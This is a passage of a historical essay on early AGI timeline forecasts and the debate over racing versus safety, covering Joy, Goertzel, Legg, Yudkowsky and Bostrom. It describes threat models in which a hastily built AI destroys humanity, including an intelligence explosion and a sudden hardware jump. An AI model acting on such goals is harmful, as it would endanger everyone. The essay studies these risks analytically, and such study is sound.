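Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerating a threat does harm. In the late eighteenth century, Thomas Malthus calculated that the population would grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up, but his forecast had helped justify harsh laws against the poor. Brown and Duguid feared that people frightened by new technologies might come to see civil liberties as a luxury, which is a reasonable concern given how intrusive Joy's proposed inspections were.

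Even so, they were grateful to Joy. They thought Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped prevent the futures the two men predicted, because people acted on the warnings. If so, society's ability to respond depends partly on people like Joy raising the alarm, and their reply is an argument against his despair more than against his wish to restrain technology.

### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec together at Stanford to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Between 700 and 800 people came, according to an attendee's report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000).

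The speakers who believed in near dates mostly agreed with one another. In the partial transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec says a computer running a billion instructions per second is about equal to a guppy. He keeps to his 1991 schedule, with reasoning robots in thirty or forty years, and says the other speakers have been talking about much the same time scale. Their agreement adds little support to Joy's date, because Joy took his ideas about robots from Kurzweil's and Moravec's books.

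John Koza invented genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by selection. In his experiments, evolving a program to imitate some tiny aspect of human intelligence had taken about 10¹⁵ operations, which he saw as a huge barrier. Billy Brown, who had debated nuclear war with Yudkowsky a year earlier, replied in a message quoted in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium* that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations per second was already under construction for about $100 million, and that AI researchers could probably afford one in a decade or so. But this answers a different question. Koza was counting the operations needed to discover a program, which may be far more than the program needs to run, and nobody knew how many such discoveries a mind would require.

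John Holland, who pioneered the evolutionary methods Koza used, thought AI had reached something of an impasse until its next breakthrough. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, doubted that robots would replace people even by 2100. In his talk, published as The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that new species usually find new niches and rarely drive out existing species. In a counterexample that Joy quoted in his essay, Moravec wrote that mammals from the north eliminated almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years after the Panama isthmus rose and joined the Americas.

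The speakers disagreed most sharply about whether anyone could stop developing the new technologies. Moravec accepted Joy's point that they needed no special materials and could be developed on a small scale, and concluded that the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero". He expected that a newly created disease would do considerable damage, but that a thousand times as many people would then work on defeating it as had worked on making it. Merkle argued for developing nanotechnology quickly, before someone with a less attractive view of the world did so. Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and The Integrity Papers reported that he evaded the question. Kurzweil read out a spoof press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software, but later conceded that pursuing everything at full speed would be naive.

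### The premise that divides Joy from Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky took the dangers Joy described seriously but called the remedies unworkable. In February 2001, when another subscriber to the extropian list mocked Joy for writing about "extreme evil", Yudkowsky replied that Joy was perfectly right and that the threats were "more or less real". The table compares their premises.

| Premise | Joy | Yudkowsky |
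|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could destroy humanity | Yes | Yes |
| When nanotechnology might arrive | Quite likely by 2020 | Even odds by 2010 or earlier |
| When AI might arrive | Possible by 2030 | 2020, without his own project |
| Defensive technology could protect people | No, it would come too late and be dangerous itself | Yes, if a superhuman AI controlled it |
| People could make a superhuman AI reliably benevolent | Very doubtful | Yes, if they understood the problem |
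| Governments could enforce a halt in time | Difficult but possible | No |

The dates by which Joy and Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology do not explain why they recommended opposite policies. If Joy had expected it by 2010, he would have had more reason to call for an immediate halt. If Yudkowsky had expected it in 2020, he would have had ten more years to build his AI, but most of his objections to a ban would still have applied.

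Their disagreement about AI matters more, because Joy wanted to stop the technology that Yudkowsky was relying on for rescue. But Yudkowsky was in a hurry only because he believed nobody could stop nanotechnology. If governments could have halted it reliably, he would have had no deadline and could have spent longer making the AI safe, though he would still have wanted to build it. Joy had already rejected every alternative to relinquishment, so if he had thought a halt was impossible, he would have had no policy left to recommend. The decisive question was therefore whether people could enforce a collective halt in time.

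Joy's own premises make enforcement look very hard. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the extropian writer Max More asked how anyone could prevent every company, government and hidden group from working on these technologies, when the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If personal computers became a million times more powerful by 2030, as Joy forecast, enough for human-level AI, inspectors would have to watch a very large number of them. Limiting the chips themselves might have been easier, since chip factories are expensive and hard to hide, but Joy did not propose it, and he expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative within the decade.

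Yudkowsky had not shown that a halt was impossible. In the Plan, he judged a complete and enforceable American ban on AI research unlikely "unless the Singularity becomes a major public issue". Joy was trying to make it a major public issue, which Yudkowsky hoped to prevent. Yudkowsky also wrote that if new laws made the work too inconvenient, his project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China, which is the kind of evasion he thought would defeat a ban.

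The predicted dates affected how much time there was to negotiate. Someone who expected nanotechnology by 2010 could reasonably doubt that governments would agree on a treaty and build an inspection system first, while Joy's dates allowed another decade for nanotechnology and two for robots. But any agreement would have to survive as computers became cheaper, and the commercial incentives to break it would remain whatever the year. A decade later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) still answered Joy by arguing that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce.

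## Ben Goertzel's ten-year goal and Shane Legg's 2028 estimate

Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg both knew the Singularity Institute well, and each took a near date as a reason to build human-level AI himself. They called it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested the name when Goertzel wanted a term for machines that could learn to do many different things. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalls that neither of them knew Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security.

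### Ten years, with enough effort

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". He ran Novamente, a small company developing an AI system, and he meant ten years of determined work. Nobody was funding such work on the scale he wanted, so the title was more an appeal than a prediction.

Goertzel treated Kurzweil's dates as the slow case because they depended on neuroscientists working out how the brain produces intelligence. In another talk from this period, he said that computer scientists could reach AGI much sooner if someone made a concerted effort to fund them. He offered 2020 as a date, joking that he liked the sound of it, and said he had no time to explain his reasoning. He added that Novamente might succeed within five years with enough money.

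None of these dates depends on how fast chips improve. Moravec argued for patience on the assumption that hardware was the bottleneck, but Goertzel thought the bottleneck was designing and writing the software, and money can buy programmers' time. When enthusiasts later asked whether he needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, he described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress and said his answer had hardly changed in five years.

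The New Atlantis reported that, at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Goertzel said he had just seven years left. But if the ten years begin only when a serious effort does, he still had all ten. By counting from 2006, he turned a conditional goal into a fixed date, 2016, for which he had given no separate grounds. The conditional version is very hard to refute, because when 2016 passed he could say that nobody had really tried.

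Ben Goertzel helped collect some evidence on whether money would have produced AGI in a decade. With Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel, he surveyed experts at a 2009 conference on AGI, a project Baum describes in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*. Most of the experts expected human-level AI within decades, and a majority favoured combining several techniques, as Ben Goertzel did. But they disagreed strongly about the timing and doubted that massive funding would achieve much, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

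### Why Goertzel thought earlier AI could be safer

Goertzel also disagreed with the Singularity Institute about how dangerous success would be. In an October 2010 essay (reprinted by Hughes's institute, IEET), he described what he called the "Scary Idea" that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AGI was "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". He accepted that AGI might threaten humanity's existence, but not that disaster was likely.

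Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) lists developing AGI sooner as one of the nine. Better computers, programming languages and algorithms keep shortening the time needed to turn a given design into a working system. Researchers who do the main work early will therefore progress slowly, which gives people time to study the first systems and develop a theory of AI ethics. If the main work starts later, it may advance faster than the theory.

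If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so an AI first built in 2026 would have about a hundred times as much computing power to grow into as one built in 2016. Yudkowsky had used the same trend in 2001 to argue that waiting made AI more dangerous. But he wanted the theory of safety to come before the machine, while Goertzel expected researchers to learn much of it from early machines. Goertzel's approach works only if those machines are weak enough to study safely and similar enough to later ones for the lessons to apply to them.

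A decade of well-funded research would also produce some of the better tools that Goertzel and Pitt worried about, so starting early might not keep progress slow for long. Their argument also doesn't fit well with the ten-year goal. If software was the bottleneck in 2006, another hundredfold improvement in hardware might not speed up AGI research much, though it could still let a finished AI improve itself faster.

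### How Legg arrived at 2028

Legg formed his view around 2001, while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He explained his reasoning to Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023). He had concluded that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would grow exponentially for at least a few decades. That would raise the reward for finding algorithms that could use them, and better algorithms would in turn make computers and data more valuable and attract more investment. He calculated that it should become possible during the 2020s to train a machine on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead eventually to AGI.

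This account explains why software should follow hardware, which Moravec had mostly assumed. But Legg gave it after large language models had made an argument about data look strong. His fullest forecast from the time, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), relies on supercomputers and neuroscience and does not mention the growth of data.

Legg had plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years. He expected them to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, even if progress slowed somewhat. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would still help, because researchers could test more ideas on them and get by with less efficient programs.

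He looked to the brain for the algorithms. Experts told him that they already had a good idea of how it learns from rewards and would understand this within ten years. The cortex was much harder, and he doubted that neuroscientists could help AGI builders much with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine-learning methods such as deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, would be powerful enough within ten years to do what the cortex does. His date depended more on this guess than on the supercomputer curve, since he expected the hardware to be ready anyway.

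For ten years Legg had predicted that AGI would arrive in 2025. In December 2009 he tried to express his beliefs as a probability distribution, and found that 2025 was his most likely year but 2028 was the average. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The average was three years later than his old prediction because it included the chance that AGI would come in the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic. TIME reported in 2023 that he had put the chance at 50% by 2028 more than twenty years earlier, but according to his own post, the date he gave then was 2025.

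| When stated | What would arrive | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AI | Most likely 2025, average 2028 | 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011, to an interviewer | Human-level AI | 50% by 2028 | 10% by 2018, 90% by 2050 |
| October 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 | – |
| December 2025 | "Minimal" AGI | 50% by 2028 | One to five years away |

At the end of 2011 Legg wrote that his prediction was unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution that assumed no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. A log-normal curve rises faster than it falls, so its average comes later than its peak. If the curve starts in 2010, peaks in 2025 and has its average in 2028, its narrowest 90% range runs from about 2018 to 2037, almost exactly what Legg had published. But he had told the interviewer in 2011 that the chance of AGI was 10% by 2018 and 90% by 2050, whereas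 this curve gives about 2% by 2018 and reaches 90% in about 2037. His central estimate was much steadier than the uncertainty he attached to it.

In the comments on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman questioned Legg's 90% confidence in an 18-year window. He argued that other people knew as much about AI and neuroscience and disagreed, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before claiming such confidence. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," and said he thought cognitive science was unlikely to help much in building AGI. He added that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that they were probably a biased sample.

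### The Halloween scenario

Legg hoped that Tenenbaum was right because he did not expect anyone to know how to make AGI safe in time. He had described the danger to about fifty people in London on 31 October 2009. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that Legg assumed on his last slide that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would be working on AI modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results and so gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops. There would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

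The danger lies in that last step up in hardware, which would give a program that was almost human-level on a desktop ten to fifteen years' worth of hardware progress in a day. Bostrom had counted the delay before researchers got access to the fastest machines as a reason to expect AI later, but in Legg's scenario it makes AI's arrival more sudden.

Wood considered two responses. The first was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which looked very hard because they worked independently in many countries. The second was to hope that AGI would take longer, which seemed reckless to him.

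### Founding DeepMind

Legg took his forecast seriously enough to go back to university, starting a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. His thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. According to MIRI's list of talks for that year's Singularity Summit, Hassabis spoke about combining neuroscience with machine learning to reach AGI, and Legg joined Goertzel and Yudkowsky on a panel about narrow and general intelligence.

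Legg largely shared the institute's view of the risk but disagreed about the remedy. In 2009 he wrote that the institute seemed to trust only a single, centrally coordinated project aiming for a provably correct design, and that relying on one such project would almost certainly fail. He proposed an organisation that would fund several promising AGI teams, replace those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to succeed, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible. DeepMind, as a single company, did not directly test this proposal.

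In 2011 Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or might be 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He also thought it was too early to demand proof of safety, because researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so purely abstract analysis would be very shaky. This reasoning supported Goertzel's wish to learn about safety by building AI, though Legg considered the danger much more serious than Goertzel did.

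His plan depended on safety work keeping up with other AI work, and at first it barely existed. Legg told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that the man agreed to work only part-time because he feared that dropping everything else would hurt his career. When Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for the technology itself, Legg found it hard to judge. He thought the company had given AI safety some credibility and had "maybe" sped AI up a bit, though others would have made many of the same advances before long.

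### The 2028 estimate in 2025

In December 2025 Legg told Google DeepMind's podcast that minimal AGI might be one to five years away, and was probably about two. He defined it as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He would test for it by giving the machine thousands of tasks on which human performance is known, then giving a team a month or two to find something typical people can do that the machine cannot. Existing systems failed because they were poor at learning new skills over time and at reasoning about images. He expected full AGI, which would match even the most exceptional human thinkers, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

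Legg could repeat "50% by 2028" for fourteen years only by growing more optimistic, because each year without AGI lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 implied by his original probability curve. In October 2023, that chance was still slightly less than 50%, close to his stated estimate. By December 2025, it was only about a third. To keep saying 50%, he must have thought that AI had advanced faster than he expected, or had an easier test in mind than in 2009, when he did not define the event he was predicting.

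### What each date gives people a reason to do

If AGI arrives within ten years only when people try very hard, people can delay it by not trying. Goertzel's goal is therefore a reason to hurry only for people who already agree with him that AGI would probably turn out well, or that it would be safer if built early. Someone who believed the "Scary Idea" could accept that ten years is achievable and conclude that nobody should fund his work.

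Legg's estimate accounts for what researchers worldwide are likely to do, so one developer's decision not to build AGI hardly changes it. On his curve, a theory of safe AI had about a 6% chance of coming too late if completed at the start of 2020, about a one-third chance if completed at the start of 2025, and about a two-thirds chance if completed at the start of 2030. In 2010, these figures were a strong argument for starting safety research at once, but they gave no reason to make AGI arrive sooner.

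These dates could justify founding an AGI company only if its founders expected to handle the technology more safely than whoever would otherwise build it first, and by a large enough margin to make up for any reduction in the time safety researchers had to work. Legg also saw a danger in persuading others that his date was right. In 2011 he said that awareness of the risk was too low, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

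## How the Singularity Institute gave up dates and haste

By the time Legg published his 2028 estimate, Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's chief thinker, no longer wanted anyone to hurry. In the Plan of 2000, he had aimed to build a superhuman AI by 2010, before nanotechnology arrived. In 2008 he was advising AI researchers not to think about rivals or deadlines. He explained the change that September in a series of autobiographical blog posts, where he writes about his younger selves as other people, with names like "Eliezer1997".

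### The hurry came before the deadline

Yudkowsky's haste predated his fear of nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls growing up believing that scientists and engineers had made life better and that regulators got in their way. His father used to say that a government like today's would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. Yudkowsky took the same attitude to AI and thought any step towards superintelligence was good.

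He also argued that building a superintelligence could do no harm. If moral truths exist, he reasoned, a superintelligence will probably discover them and act on them. If they don't, nothing has any value, so a world in which an AI kills everyone is no worse than the present one. He refuted this argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It fails if a machine can know what is right and not care. It also fails if things have value because people value them, since an AI that killed everyone would then destroy a great deal.

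In 1997 or 1998 he debated whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnological weapons. Other enthusiasts expected defence to be easy, with unbreakable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear bomb, and that nobody could secure even computer networks, where engineers control every bit. During the debate he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. Ten years later he observed that he had already been planning to do this and had only found a different reason for it.

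If he is right, the nanotechnology deadline explains the Plan's schedule but not the wish to hurry. His account may be too neat, because he wrote it from memory to illustrate how people find new arguments for old plans. But his early writing supports it. In the 1996 essay where he predicted that computers would match brains in 2021, he already said he would like to do it sooner.

### Friendly AI at the same speed

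In 2000 Yudkowsky began working on how to give an AI a morality. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he first thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless and a superintelligence had no moral truths to find. By 2001 he had given up the idea of an open-source project, but he still felt that time was short. The institute planned to start writing code as soon as it had enough money.

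He had abandoned the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, yet his strategy hardly changed. He blamed this on having changed his mind gradually. He had admitted a 10% chance that he was wrong, then a 20% chance, and each admission was small enough for him to repair his arguments and carry on. In 2008 he thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything he had built on the old assumption.

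In 2001 he repeated the standard arguments against relinquishment, several of which appear in that year's policy chapter. He was looking for reasons to continue, but that doesn't make those reasons false. In 2008 he still believed that most of the harm technology's defenders expected from regulation was real, and that governments would struggle to do anything sensible about Friendly AI. But he had lost much of his faith in scientists and private companies as well. He could also imagine laws that might help if it was enough for most AIs to be safe, such as one requiring researchers to report how they planned to make their AIs Friendly.

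### What changed his mind

Yudkowsky traces his reversal to an idea he had while trying to write a science-fiction story. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he had been comparing human intelligence with the natural selection that produced it. For the story, he invented a physical effect that made certain outcomes happen without either thinking or evolving. These three very different things all steered events into a narrow range of outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. Such a process need not have anything like human wishes or wisdom, and it could steer towards any outcome.

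He then reviewed the goals he had designed for an AI in 1997 and concluded that such a machine would have wiped out humanity. As far as the design made sense, the AI would have converted everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as stored energy and computers with no programs to run. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates this to late 2002. He decided he had to stop and say "I'm not ready."

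Yudkowsky reversed his position before any of his dates had arrived, so he could not have been reacting to a failed one. Earlier in 2002 he had given his range for the singularity as 2005 to 2020. His preferred target was three years away, and the years in which he thought nanotechnology most likely to appear were at least that far off. A commenter who remembered the period thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier. Yudkowsky was unsure of the order of events and even the years, but either version puts the reversal well before 2005.

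He still thought there was little time before AI arrived. On 9 December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see other organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, but that too few people would pay for it, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking". He no longer believed, however, that a quick success would save anyone.

A forecaster who misses a date can choose a later one and keep the same plan, as Moravec did when he "rescheduled" humanlike machines. Yudkowsky's discovery was harder to absorb, because an AI that is almost certain to kill everyone is not worth rushing to finish, even if another disaster is expected soon.

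This conclusion depends on the risk from a hurried AI being very high, which Yudkowsky argued from theory. He thought that safe designs were a tiny fraction of all possible designs, so a team that did not know how to find one would almost certainly build an unsafe AI. A commenter named Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process of the kind Yudkowsky described, and that the elegance of the theory might tempt people to build such a process. Yudkowsky agreed that people do not consistently maximise anything, but kept his conclusion. If Roko was right, some hurried AIs might be much less dangerous than the 1997 design, which would weaken the case against haste but not eliminate it.

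### "Someone else will take the prize"

Yudkowsky also attributed his years of haste to the way AI researchers gained status by saying they were ready to write code and lost it by saying they did not yet know how. Goertzel replied in the comments that trying to understand a problem before building anything was "theoretical AI research", and that a good part of the academic field already did it. Yudkowsky had dismissed academic AI in the Plan, although his new way of working was already respectable in universities.

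More seriously, Legg thought a team that tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that waited for a solution was unlikely to be first. In a later comment he added that the institute was one small group among many and had chosen an even harder version of the problem.

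Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness is part of the design of an AI, not a module that someone can add. He had noticed that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had solved, and defended this by pointing to their competitors. He wrote that people would not see what the problem required until they could turn their backs on "your rivals and the ticking clock". In the post itself, he says that he too used to warn about being beaten, and that he could imagine losing a race far more vividly than killing everyone by mistake.

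Invented numbers make the two positions easier to compare. If every rival's AI would be fatal, the chance of a good outcome is the chance that the institute finishes first multiplied by the chance that its AI is safe. A careful project with a 5% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of being safe has a 4% chance of a good outcome. A hurried project with a 30% chance of finishing first and a 1% chance of being safe has a 0.3% chance. In this example, hurrying is better only if the hurried AI has more than about a 13% chance of being safe.

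Even if Legg was right that the careful project would probably lose, Yudkowsky could still be right not to hurry. But 4% is a terrible chance. One commenter replied to Legg that if he was correct, "then we're all doomed." Making the rivals safer is more promising. Another commenter later suggested that if one group finished a theory of Friendliness while another was finishing an AI, they might combine the two. That would work only if the theory was general enough to apply to another group's AI and that group wanted to use it.

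Carl Shulman thought the racing argument was not wrong in itself, since a slightly careless project may be better than a much more careless one, but he warned that people use it in a biased way. Another commenter asked whether Yudkowsky's caution would have justified delaying the water wheel until someone proved it safe. It would not have, because people could rebuild a failed water wheel, and Yudkowsky's rule of not proceeding until he knew it was safe makes sense only for mistakes that leave nobody to try again.

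### What the institute did next

The institute changed more slowly than this story suggests. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes a 2003 recruitment page, "So you want to be a seed AI programmer". According to the page, the work would probably be in Java, competition for the few places open to non-geniuses would be very tight, and a doctorate in AI was close to being a disadvantage. No more than about a year after deciding he was not ready, Yudkowsky was still looking for people to write the program and still had little use for academic AI. When asked about the page in 2017, he did not retract it, but compared it to an old scientific paper that he would write differently now.

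The institute's publicity was also slow to change. In 2006 the institute still promised on its website to accelerate the singularity, and the Summits brought Kurzweil's dates to a large audience for years after that.

Yudkowsky has since disowned most of what he wrote in the years of haste. On his homepage, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." He has called his writing from 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". The disavowal covers the Plan, its estimates for nanotechnology and the policy chapter. But in 2008 he still accepted many of the old arguments about regulation, so the disavowal is best read as a warning to check whether he still holds a view.

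### What a delay costs

The earlier haste had also rested on what would be lost by waiting. Bostrom estimated this loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which was published after Yudkowsky's reversal and so did not cause it. His opening calculation seems to favour enormous haste. The local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every century without space colonisation loses 10²³ possible lives, or about 10¹⁴ a second. With minds running on computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second, assuming 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, Bostrom's own upper estimate from 1998.

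Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians, who want to produce as much total well-being as possible, should care far more about safety than about speed. A delay loses only the years at the start, whereas extinction loses all of them. Suppose a colonised future would last *T* years, and humanity has probability *p* of reaching it. Its expected length is *p* × *T*. Raising *p* by one percentage point is then worth a delay of

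*d* = 0.01 × *T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01) years.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, *d* is about 10 million years when success is nearly certain and nearly 20 million when success is only 50% likely. By the same formula, finishing in 2010 instead of 2020 would add only ten years to a billion, which justifies an extra risk of at most about one in a hundred million.

The result holds even if the astronomical assumptions change greatly. If the future lasts only 10,000 years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is still worth a century of delay. The result depends much more on counting people who do not exist yet. Bostrom accepted that speed matters more if only people now alive count, since many of them will die while they wait. On that view, at the death rate cited in the Plan, a one-percentage-point reduction is worth only about 13 months of delay. Someone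 who expects AI to cure death and gives no weight to future generations can therefore have a strong reason to hurry.

In the same year, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reached a conclusion that sounds like the Plan. Bostrom argued that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to face that risk in any case. A superintelligence could then protect them from other dangers, including war or terrorism with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive the risks of both. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to minimise the overall risk.

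The two papers are consistent, because in both a policy is judged by its effect on the chance of survival. In *Ethical Issues*, speed is valuable only because it shortens the period in which another technology might kill everyone. But "great care" and "as soon as possible" conflict, and Bostrom did not say how to weigh one against the other. He also assumed that building superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever people do it. If safety research reduces that danger over time, the best time to build depends on how fast the danger falls and how dangerous it is to wait.

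The table gives an invented example in which a superintelligence built today has a 50% chance of causing extinction, and research halves that risk every ten years. Nanotechnology also poses a constant yearly risk of extinction until a safe superintelligence removes the danger.

| Yearly risk from nanotechnology | Best time to wait | Chance of survival after waiting | Chance of survival without waiting |
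|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29 years | 81% | 50% |
| 1% | 20 years | 72% | 50% |
| 2% | 12 years | 62% | 50% |
| 5% | 2½ years | 51% | 50% |
| 7% or more | None | – | 50% |

On these figures, haste is right only if nanotechnology is about as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed in 2000. With a yearly risk of 1%, "as soon as possible" should mean in twenty years. This assumes that somebody is working on safety in the meantime, since waiting is useless otherwise.

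### An intelligence explosion without a year

None of this needed a prediction of when AI would arrive, but the word "singularity" still made people think of Kurzweil's graphs. At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky had told his audience that the word covered three separate ideas. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, published that month by MIRI (2007), he also gives each school a modest core claim and a strong claim, and argues that the core claims support one another but the strong ones tend to conflict.

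| School | Strong claim | What it implies about dates |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential | People can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Predicting a superhuman mind would take a mind at least as intelligent | Nobody can forecast what happens after AI |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Each improvement in intelligence leads to more than one further improvement | Progress speeds up sharply after AI, whenever that is |

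Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts two of these claims. He predicts what minds far beyond his own will do, and he assumes they will improve computers no faster than human engineers did.

Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to *k* others of similar size, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. When *k* is 0.9, the total never exceeds ten improvements. When *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred, and the process continues until it reaches a physical limit. The danger depends on whether *k* is above 1 and how quickly one round follows another, neither of which can be used to predict the year the first round begins.

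This means that no failed forecast can refute the risk argument, but it also makes the argument harder to test. A critic could test Vinge's range by waiting until 2030, but nobody can measure *k* for a machine that does not exist. Yudkowsky also still described the change as near, in vague terms. His summary of Vinge's view says that technology will surpass human intelligence "shortly", and his homepage says "very shortly", though only by the standards of history. Without some expectation that the change is near, a reader could accept the whole argument and still leave the problem to later centuries.

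### From one year to a spread of years

The institute next expressed that expectation as a probability distribution over possible dates. Bostrom had already reasoned in terms of probability in *Ethical Issues*. He saw no good reason to dismiss the chance of superintelligence within the lifetime of people then alive as negligible, and thought even a small chance of it soon would deserve serious attention. His 2008 postscript also gave odds.

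In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) proposed replacing stories about AI with probability distributions over many variables at once. They introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application that combined a visitor's estimates in a structured model. Visitors could start from curves based on experts' statements. McCarthy, for instance, had remarked that human-level AI might take five years or 500, and the application presented this as a reason for wide confidence bounds.

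A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps sounds likely. If a forecast has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening after the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 11%. Yudkowsky's hour-by-hour account of 8 January 2008 had many steps. A model with separate inputs also shows where people disagree, since two visitors can accept the same hardware trend but give very different estimates for the software. The model cannot improve those estimates, and a precise curve can make a guess about software look like a measurement.

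Evidence was also growing against trusting anyone's date. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They argued that there are strong theoretical reasons to expect such predictions to be poor, and found that the experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked much like those of non-experts and older predictions that had already failed.

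Muehlhauser, who was by then running the institute, argued in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) that nobody could be confident that AI would come within thirty years, or that it would take more than a hundred. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* summarises three grounds for this uncertainty: surveys of experts are unreliable, better hardware is not enough without software, and software may advance in jumps. The possibility of jumps is a reason to widen the range in both directions. Researchers at the institute compared a trend in AI to one man digging a ten-kilometre ditch at 100 metres a day. He should finish in 100 days, but the ditch will be done sooner if twenty others join him.

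Other writers still extrapolated hardware trends to get a date. The journalist Kevin Drum did so in a 2013 article, listed by AI Impacts, and arrived at about 2040.

In the same year, Fallenstein and Mennen showed how to make a forecast with almost no information. According to AI Impacts, they used a Pareto distribution to model the time until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. This distribution leaves a substantial probability of very long waits. The field was about sixty years old, and they got a median of about sixty more years, depending on the exact curve. In the simplest such curve, the chance of no sign after another *t* years is 60 ÷ (60 + *t*). That gives a 14% chance of a sign within ten years, 50% within sixty and 63% within a hundred.

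Someone waiting for a trend-derived date, such as Kurzweil's 2029, grows more expectant each year as it approaches, but on the Pareto curve each year without a sign makes the remaining wait look longer. After forty such years, the median wait would be another hundred. The curve ignores all evidence about computers and algorithms, so it is a reasonable starting point only for someone who thinks that evidence tells us very little.

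### Reasons to start early

After the Singularity Institute gave up the date, the main remaining reason for urgency was that safety research might take a long time and nobody knew how much time there was. If a theory of safe AI takes twenty years, the simple Pareto curve gives a 25% chance that the sign will appear before the theory is ready. If researchers wait ten years to begin, the chance rises to 33%. For a five-year theory, the same delay raises the chance from 8% to 20%. Starting promptly is therefore worthwhile even on a curve whose median is sixty years away, and it does not require anyone to build an AI faster.

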